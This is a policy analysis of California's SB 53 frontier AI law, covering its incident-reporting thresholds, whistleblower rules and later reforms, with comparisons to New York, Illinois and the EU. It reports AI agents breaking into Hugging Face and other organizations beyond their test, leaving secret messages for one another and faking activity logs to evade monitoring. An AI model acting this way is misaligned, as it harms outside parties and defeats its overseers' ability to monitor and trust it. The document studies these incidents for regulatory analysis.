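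Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how many reports these channels have brought in. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports must be anonymized and aggregated, which will be hard if only two or three companies have filed anything. The state's register entry for the office's incident report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates through 2038 and no filings. The state does not appear to have published any other count.

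### How the list of incidents shrank

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025, had the same four but defined most of them more broadly. One kind concerns a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the model's output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without going through its developer.

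| Kind of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
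| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Reportable only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50, which widened the second kind, but the other three became narrower. The committee's September analysis lists the restriction to incidents "that actually result in harm" among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

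Theft of model weights shows how much the change matters. Under the final law, a foreign intelligence service could copy the most powerful model in California, and the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident unless someone was hurt. A report at that point would be a poor warning, because the thief would already have the model and could remove its safeguards.

The 24-hour rule has the same problem, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrates the rule with a developer detecting that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon. If the weapon has not yet harmed anyone, that event doesn't seem to fit any of the four kinds of incident. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, but it is odd for an emergency rule not to require it in the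 committee's own example.

### The Hugging Face attack, category by category

OpenAI had reduced some of its models' safeguards for a test of their hacking ability, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

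The rule on weights did not apply because the attack injured nobody. The rule on catastrophic harm did not apply either, since the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but the rule on loss of control also requires death or bodily injury.

The July 2025 draft would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, because it also covered a loss of control that damaged someone's money or property, with no minimum amount. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack imposed a real cost on a company that had nothing to do with the test. Deleting a few words about property, ten months before the attack, probably removed OpenAI's duty to report it.

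The remaining category is deception, which has three conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that added evidence. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the OpenAI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer relies on looks very much like deception aimed at monitoring.

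The condition about evaluations belongs only to the rule on deception, and it excludes only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behavior itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the condition.

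They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy because the attack did limited financial harm. It showed that models can hack on their own, but most improvements in AI also raise the possible consequences of a failure. A reasonable reply is that California's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control, and these models did both. The rule on deception also depends on how much risk an event reveals, not how much harm it did. OpenAI itself called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident."

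By the end of August, the attack at least plausibly fit the rule on deception. But a company deciding whether to file can choose a reading that doesn't require it to, and the words "materially increased" are vague enough to make that easy.

Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to such conditions. Officials often have to investigate to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event points to a larger danger. SB 53 requires a report only if both are true, so the company has to settle both questions before the state learns there is anything to investigate.

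### The August hearing

The Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack on August 10. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He testified about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so his answer doesn't settle how the law applies to the faked logs.

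Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

That doubt applies more to some duties than to others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but an office that receives no incident reports cannot easily tell whether a company had nothing to report or kept quiet. The high threshold makes this harder because officials expect almost no reports, so a year without any doesn't look suspicious, as it would if they expected ten.

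An agency spokesperson defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable, since an emergency agency has no use for a report on every phishing email or lost laptop. But critics of the law mostly want a much narrower requirement that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, in which the AI was the attacker and its developer did not intend the attack.

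Arnold and Llerena suggest a better way to keep the volume manageable. States could require burdensome disclosures only for the most serious events and ask for a brief notice in a wider range of cases, such as those revealing unexpected behavior, advanced hacking or biological abilities, or a failure of a company's safeguards. SB 53's incident report is already brief, so a broader duty to file one would add little work for companies.

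Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." But the law's yearly review of definitions does not cover the four kinds of incident, so the Legislature would have to take those up on its own initiative. Moses notes that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend ways to expand incident reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces the state's next steps.

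### New York's deadline and Europe's definition

New York's 72-hour deadline will be useful in an emergency, but it makes no difference when the developer has no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts in all three states about whether the developer had to report it. New York's main advantage is that its AI office can make rules, which could widen the list of reportable incidents. California's emergency office has no comparable power.

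The European Union defines the serious incidents that companies must report more broadly. Companies must report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and include possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports.

According to Agent Liability EU, a website on compliance with the act, events that count as serious include death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights obligations, and serious damage to property or the environment. One death could be enough, and property damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion.

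Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the act, though similar future incidents may not be. On a plain reading, damage to property seems the most natural ground for reporting it. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the AI Office, so European officials heard from the company about an event that California officials read their own state's law as not covering.

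A broader definition doesn't guarantee reports, though. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) describes RubyGems, a separate OpenAI security incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv adds that the act is not entirely clear about how grave an incident must be to count as "serious". That term is open to interpretation, as is "materially increased".

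The more important difference may be what a regulator can do when a company tells it too little. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In October, a Commission vice-president disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, says the requests concern the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

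Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, so the companies may contest the requests. But the AI Office can ask follow-up questions under the law that created the reporting duty, whereas SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the attack, and lawsuits may force the release of more documents, but neither depends on an SB 53 incident report.

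### What whistleblowers can report

An employee could in principle tell the state about events that companies don't have to report, but SB 53's own protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents.

The act protects covered employees who reasonably believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or, more surprisingly, the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee who used the state's own incident portal might need other laws for protection.

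If the attack was not reportable, OpenAI did not violate SB 53 by keeping quiet about it. To be protected as a whistleblower, a safety employee who told the attorney general before the company announced the attack would have had to argue that it revealed a specific and substantial danger, or that OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework. Either argument might succeed, but the employee would be risking a career on it. The high threshold for company reports therefore also makes whistleblowing less safe.

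Employees who qualify get substantial help. If one shows that reporting a concern probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. A court can block retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly reports could matter even if nobody goes to the state, because they make it harder for directors to claim that they had not heard about a concern.

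The July 2025 draft protected many more people. It covered all employees of large developers, outside firms that work on catastrophic risk, and those firms' staff. They needed only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk, without the further test of a specific and substantial danger. According to the committee's September analysis, the cuts removed the bill's protection for third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its flaws).

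Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that these late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" seems too strong for the safety staff who remain covered, since the burden of proof alone could decide a case. The word is fair for outside experts, because SB 53 would not protect them if they took an alarming discovery to the attorney general. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from outside researchers.

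Business groups criticized the provisions for the opposite reason. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that existing whistleblower law was already strong, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a test. They were worried about employers, but a vague test is also a problem for employees, who have to predict how a court will read it before deciding whether to speak.

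### Near misses

Regulators have good reason to collect reports of failures that hurt nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier companies lose control of a model 200 times a year and that one case in 1,000 injures someone. If only injuries were reportable, the state would receive about one report every five years and miss the other 999 failures. Reports of those failures could show which safeguards fail most often, and they would arrive early enough to prevent some of the injuries. The state would almost certainly learn that an AI system had killed 50 people even without a special reporting form.

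The number of near misses is unknown. By September 2026, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of them. Reuters had just linked OpenAI to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. KQED points out that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

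Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what outsiders may examine. METR and Redwood could investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the security failures. These are among the first things a regulator would want to know. Voluntary disclosure can also put more open companies at a disadvantage, since a company that publishes a detailed account attracts more criticism than one that publishes nothing.

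The Hugging Face attack came to light because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it, not because of SB 53. OpenAI has a plausible argument that the California law did not require it to do so. The law did make it easier to see that the state had no clear right to be told. Without SB 53, legislators could still have held a hearing about OpenAI, but no state official would have had the job of receiving such reports, and there would have been no definition to test the attack against. With that definition in place, Snow had to explain publicly why the attack did not meet it, and critics could identify the words that excluded the attack. Five weeks later, the governor asked for recommendations on broader reporting.

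This is a real benefit, and it fits the supporters' argument that a named risk and a responsible office give later reforms a starting point. But it is limited, because it depended on an attack whose victim had already gone public. If a model escapes and only its developers know, nobody will hold a hearing on why the law didn't cover it.

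## Whether the wording spreads and hardens into later rules

Supporters of SB 53 predicted that later laws would build on its terms. New York and Illinois have already copied its definition of catastrophic risk, so the supporters were right about the wording. But a definition places no burden on a company until a legislature attaches a duty to it, and legislators have often borrowed a definition without adopting the strictest duties that came with it.

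### A number that outlived its law

The computing threshold is the oldest part of SB 53's vocabulary. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The figure was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own, and no publicly known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

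By then Senator Scott Wiener had used the threshold in SB 1047, which also required a training cost above $100 million. New York's original RAISE Act combined the same two tests, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states' laws, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. SB 53 kept the computing test but dropped the cost test, and New York did the same when it amended its act in March 2026.

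The current definition also counts the computing used to fine-tune a model after its original training, so fine-tuning can push an older model over the threshold. But New York dropped its own rule on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. Under the original act, a model distilled from a frontier model could count as a frontier model even if its own training used less computing than the threshold.

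Legislators probably kept the number because it was convenient. Developers' lawyers already knew it, and a legislator who proposed a different one would have had to defend it. It had become a focal point, in McAdams's terms, even though the European Union chose a figure a tenth as large. Because training runs have grown, the same number now covers many more models than it did in 2023.

### How 100 people became 50

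California's SB 1047 concerned models that might "cause or materially enable a critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties, with no number specified, or at least $500 million in damage. New York's legislature kept the term "critical harm" when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

A month later, the draft of SB 53 had almost the same figures under the name "catastrophic risk", so California may have borrowed from New York first. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring New York's framework. That is true of the 2026 amendments but can't be true of the original act, which New York's legislators passed before SB 53 contained any transparency duties.

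The final version of SB 53 broadened the definition by cutting the figure from 100 people to 50, but other changes narrowed it. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), while the final law covers only a single incident. Under the July wording, thousands of small frauds by one model could plausibly have counted as a scheme.

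The draft also covered a model that assisted in a cyberattack, so it would have included the human-directed attacks that the final law appears to leave out. Comparing only the casualty figures would suggest that California had strengthened the definition.

| Text | Name for the harm | Threshold | Strictest duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Critical harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | No release at unreasonable risk; safety testing; yearly audits |
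| RAISE Act, original version | Critical harm | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | No deployment at unreasonable risk; yearly audits |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft with committee amendments | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | Yearly audits from 2030 |
| SB 53, final version | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework |
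| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework |
| Illinois law, signed July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Yearly audits from 2028 |

### What New York gave up

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the ban on large developers deploying a frontier model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", the requirement for a yearly independent audit, and the protections for employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

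In return, New York now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as California does. The amended act also added a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers, kept the original 72-hour deadline for other incidents and created the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

There is good evidence that California's text influenced these changes. Cooley describes New York's framework requirements as copied from SB 53. In October 2025, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested that Hochul might request amendments to bring the two laws closer together, which it thought would help the states answer the charge that they were creating a "patchwork" of rules. SB 53 gave a governor who wanted a lighter law a model that another large state had already approved.

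Hochul also objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an analysis by another law firm, DWT. That is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable risk", but a yearly audit is a fairly specific duty. California's example better explains why the audit was dropped, since SB 53 doesn't require one. Neither explanation accounts for why the whistleblower section was dropped, because SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

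Whether California's text did harm as an anchor depends on what Hochul would have done without it. She had made her signature conditional on changes, so the original act had little chance of taking effect as written. She might have vetoed it, in which case California's text helped save a weaker law. She might instead have negotiated changes that kept the audit. The record doesn't settle which she would have done, but it does show that an anchor can weaken a stronger law. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears the same effect in Congress.

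### What Illinois added

Illinois had no frontier AI law, so borrowing from California could only add to its rules. State Representative Daniel Didech's bill took California's definition and added the independent audits that California dropped in 2025 and New York dropped in March 2026. Supporters of a shared definition expect it to help in this way.

OpenAI supported the bills in both New York and Illinois, according to The Next Web, although it had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. By then, the familiar definition may have made an audit requirement look like a modest addition to an existing system. But Illinois also copied California's list of reportable incidents, including its gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, points out that the public learned of recent AI incidents from researchers, government evaluators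 and voluntary disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

### Who can change the definitions

A definition can harden when changing it becomes more difficult than working with it, or when a regulator turns a vague phrase into a precise rule. California and New York have given their officials very different powers to change definitions or make them precise.

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, he announced that the Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year (Governor of California, 2025). But the law limits those recommendations to the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers.

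The July 2025 draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" without a new vote in the Legislature. It would also have required the attorney general to alert legislators promptly, with a proposal, if smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law mentions that risk only in a finding.

New York's office could issue binding rules on when a risk is "material" or when a series of attacks counts as one incident, two questions that California has left to developers and courts. It probably could not lower the threshold from 50 people to 20, because a court would likely strike down a regulation that contradicted the statute.

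The office will also have a dependable source of money, since large developers must pay its operating expenses. From 2028 it must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, including any updates to the act that it recommends. Those recommendations can cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's review cannot. Baumgartner and Jones's argument that institutions outlast bursts of public attention therefore fits New York particularly well, even though its statute lost many duties.

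The European Union has gone furthest in turning broad words into precise rules. The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The code also names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

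Companies do not have to sign the code, but those that refuse must find another way to show that they comply with the act. The Commission can also change the act's computing threshold without new legislation. Europe's vague definition has produced more detailed duties than California's precise one because European officials had the authority to add the missing detail.

State definitions could also influence federal rules. California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, but only if the standard is at least roughly as strict and aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A federal agency that wanted to spare companies duplicate paperwork would have a reason to write its standard with the state definition in mind.

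*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes early federal steps that might lead to such a standard. In October, a White House task force put a defense official in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to such incidents.

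### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave companies and legislators a reason to revisit SB 53. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of these models for serious incidents and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

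OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without requiring a death or a $1 billion loss. It would leave out a model's escape from control inside its developer's own network, which could be an equally useful warning.

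Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had followed OpenAI's earlier resistance to the bill, found the company's account of its support "a little funny" but welcomed the request. Calvin wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before its release, so it helps for them to hear this from OpenAI. SB 53 already covered risks from internal use, but evidently not everyone had picked up the idea from it.

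Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could shield OpenAI from competition, because large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state requirements. The objection is weaker if the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Kimura worried that the duties might eventually reach more companies, but also thought the protections might be necessary.

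OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard. This resembles the supporters' anchoring argument, but here a regulated company is making it. A company that expects Congress to copy the states has a strong interest in what the states write. That is a reason to examine how its proposals define the incidents they cover, though it doesn't make the proposals bad.

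### The legislators and the governor respond

On September 4, Wiener, Didech and New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, who between them wrote the three state laws, called on AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they wanted third parties to verify the agreement. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the agreement as a replacement for government action.

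Newsom signed an executive order two weeks later. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. It had to consider four in particular:

- placing independent auditors inside the offices of large frontier developers;
- requiring independent verification of their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
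- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- expanding the definition of "critical safety incident" to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those recently reported.

The order relies heavily on SB 53's vocabulary, which let the governor ask for a change to a named definition and apply new duties to "large frontier developers" without defining the term. But the order never uses the phrase "catastrophic risk". The useful terms were those that identify a company, a document or a reportable event.

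The kill switch in Newsom's order appears to come from SB 1047 rather than SB 53. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had reduced SB 1047's shutdown requirement to a disclosure duty, and the final law does not include shutdown among the topics that a framework must cover.

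### Audits without a duty to be audited

The order also sped up two audit laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 lets the state recognize expert auditors, called independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a registry for anyone who audits AI systems. As Moses notes, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

Both bills predate the July attack. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered AB 1405 in 2025, the bill would have required the state to start enrolling auditors by 2027. According to Moses, the signed law starts the registry in 2029, but the governor's order appears to move the work up to December 2027. The order also sets a May 1, 2027 deadline for the procedures and criteria for recognizing verification organizations.

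The California Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the State Assembly analyzed it on July 1. The version in that analysis had minimum standards, which would test whether a system complied with state law, and advanced standards, which would test whether it was substantially safer than the law required. An audit under a minimum standard could therefore check compliance with SB 53, but SB 813 did not itself define "catastrophic risk".

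These laws could still make a later duty easier to impose. The 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed its audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. If California has a registry and recognized auditors by the end of 2027, opponents will find it harder to argue that nobody can do the audits. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so the same firms could have customers there even if California never requires an audit.

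### The November recommendations

The state published its recommendations on November 18, two days after the deadline. They go well beyond the four changes Governor Newsom had asked the agency to consider. According to the governor's summary, they call for the state to set baseline safety standards and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

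According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, which is shorter than New York's. The state would also license auditors and could revoke their licenses.

The report also suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. State assignment would reduce that pressure, though auditors might still need a company's cooperation to do their work.

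Several of the proposals would restore provisions that California had vetoed or cut.

| Proposal of November 2026 | Earlier text with a similar provision | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory independent audits or verification | SB 1047; original RAISE Act; July 2025 draft of SB 53 | None |
| Ability to shut down a model | SB 1047 | None |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Original RAISE Act; July 2025 draft of SB 53 | Covers only certain employees |
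| Reporting of more kinds of incident | July 2025 draft of SB 53 | Mostly limited to incidents that cause harm |
| State licensing of auditors | SB 813 has a voluntary version | None |
| Cap on recursive self-improvement | None of these | None |

This history complicates the anchoring claim. SB 53 supplied terms and a statute to amend, but much of the substance came from rejected text, so a failed bill can evidently influence later rules too. Critics who wanted to hold out for a stronger law in 2025 could reasonably point out that SB 1047's ideas persisted without being enacted.

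None of the November proposals had become law by early December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called for verification, "not pinky promises", and pledged quick action, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

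On December 1, Newsom announced that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* adds that he planned another order to let agencies start preparing before the bills passed. New California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 might not apply until 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to speed it up.

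### How much the incidents explain

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit requirement on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the attack could not have caused it. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for mandatory outside testing and for the power to block unsafe releases. In 2024, Anthropic expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought its design still needed years of experiment.

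SB 53's wording does not explain the move toward audits very well either, because SB 53 has no audit requirement, while the earlier SB 1047 had one. The Assembly committee's July 1 analysis instead cites growing support for independent evaluation from industry, federal policymakers and other states. SB 53 may have contributed to that support by making unverified company reports more visible, but rapid advances in AI also contributed.

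The incidents explain the changes after July much better. In the opening recitals of his order, Newsom gives as reasons that AI agents hacked companies, in some cases undetected for months, and that people apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected to a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". By September 2026 he had incidents to cite. He also had a political motive, since many people expect him to run for president and he has contrasted California's approach with Trump's.

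Australia is a rough comparison because it had no law like SB 53. In September 2026, its government ordered a review after OpenAI told it that an AI agent had infiltrated government websites, including a portal for Medicare statistics. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review's advice to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misbehavior by AI systems as well as cyberattacks. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on November 10.

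The headline goes too far. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that Australia has only agreed to consider a reporting duty. Still, Australia took about as long as California to go from an incident to a proposal for mandatory reporting. The White House also began to demand disclosure without a federal statute on catastrophic AI risk. Governments can evidently come to want incident reports without using SB 53's vocabulary.

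The vocabulary helped California say what it wanted. Australian officials had to consider whether to create a reporting duty, while California's could propose a wider definition and a shorter deadline for an existing one. This advantage is modest, and some of it came from having a statute and a responsible office rather than from the wording. The casualty figure seems to have helped least, because OpenAI's proposal and Newsom's order were both meant to cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which fell below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

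## Whether weak language displaces stronger duties

California's legislature passed a much stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047, before it passed SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Critics can therefore point out that California has a weak law instead of a strong one, but it is harder to show that SB 53 is the reason.

### SB 1047 and SB 53, duty by duty

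According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, SB 1047's main duties would have required developers, before releasing a covered model, to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and then take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. SB 53 requires neither.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required before release | Company describes its own approach |
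| Release | Forbidden at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No limit set by the state |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut a model down before it starts training it | None |
| Audits | Yearly and independent, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours; no injury needed | Within 15 days; mostly limited to incidents that cause harm |
| Data centers | Must check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | None |
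| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

The penalties differ even more than the duties. For a model whose computing power cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first harmful violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million regardless of the model's cost.

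SB 1047 would also have been more likely to bring the Hugging Face attack to the state's attention. It treated a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of a company's controls, as a reportable incident if the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, even if the model did not injure or deceive anyone. Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack "demonstrably" increased the risk, much as it can dispute whether the risk was "materially increased" under SB 53.

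It is less clear that SB 1047's audits would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have let California start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to guard against loss of control. But the audits would not have begun until 2026, so OpenAI might not have completed its first one by July. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill, which might not have involved probing the test environment that failed.

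### Whether a stronger law was still available

Several people who worked on these bills now call Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 a mistake. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local they estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. But SB 53 had no transparency duties until July 2025, so those duties cannot have led to the veto.

By 2025, the stronger bill, SB 1047, had no obvious way to become law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 of the Assembly's 80 members, and fewer than 50 had voted for the bill. The legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years. A new bill with the same duties would have gone to the governor who had vetoed SB 1047, and he would be in office until January 2027. If an override and a new bill were the only ways to enact those duties, the alternative to SB 53 was no law.

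Critics can make the narrower claim that the final SB 53 displaced a better version, the July draft, which had audits and larger fines. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed that draft. After he vetoed SB 1047, he convened an expert group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as near-term priorities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, which calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. If he wanted to follow that group's advice, he could have accepted a bill without audits and might have refused to sign one with them.

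Newsom made a version of the displacement argument in his veto message, but against the stronger bill. He warned that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The same objection applies to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and requires less for the models it covers. Newsom also called for "clear and enforceable" consequences, which is difficult to reconcile with SB 53's $1 million cap on penalties.

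The period after SB 53 passed is a better test of whether weak language reduces political demand for stronger duties. If Murray Edelman was right about reassurance, officials should answer people who ask for more by saying that the state has already acted. Newsom's office did so in September 2026, when Mission Local asked about the veto and his spokesperson replied that the question "ignores that the Governor signed subsequent legislation in 2025". But that same month Newsom issued the order that revived parts of SB 1047. Being able to point to SB 53 did not hold off critics' demands for long once the attack had alarmed people.

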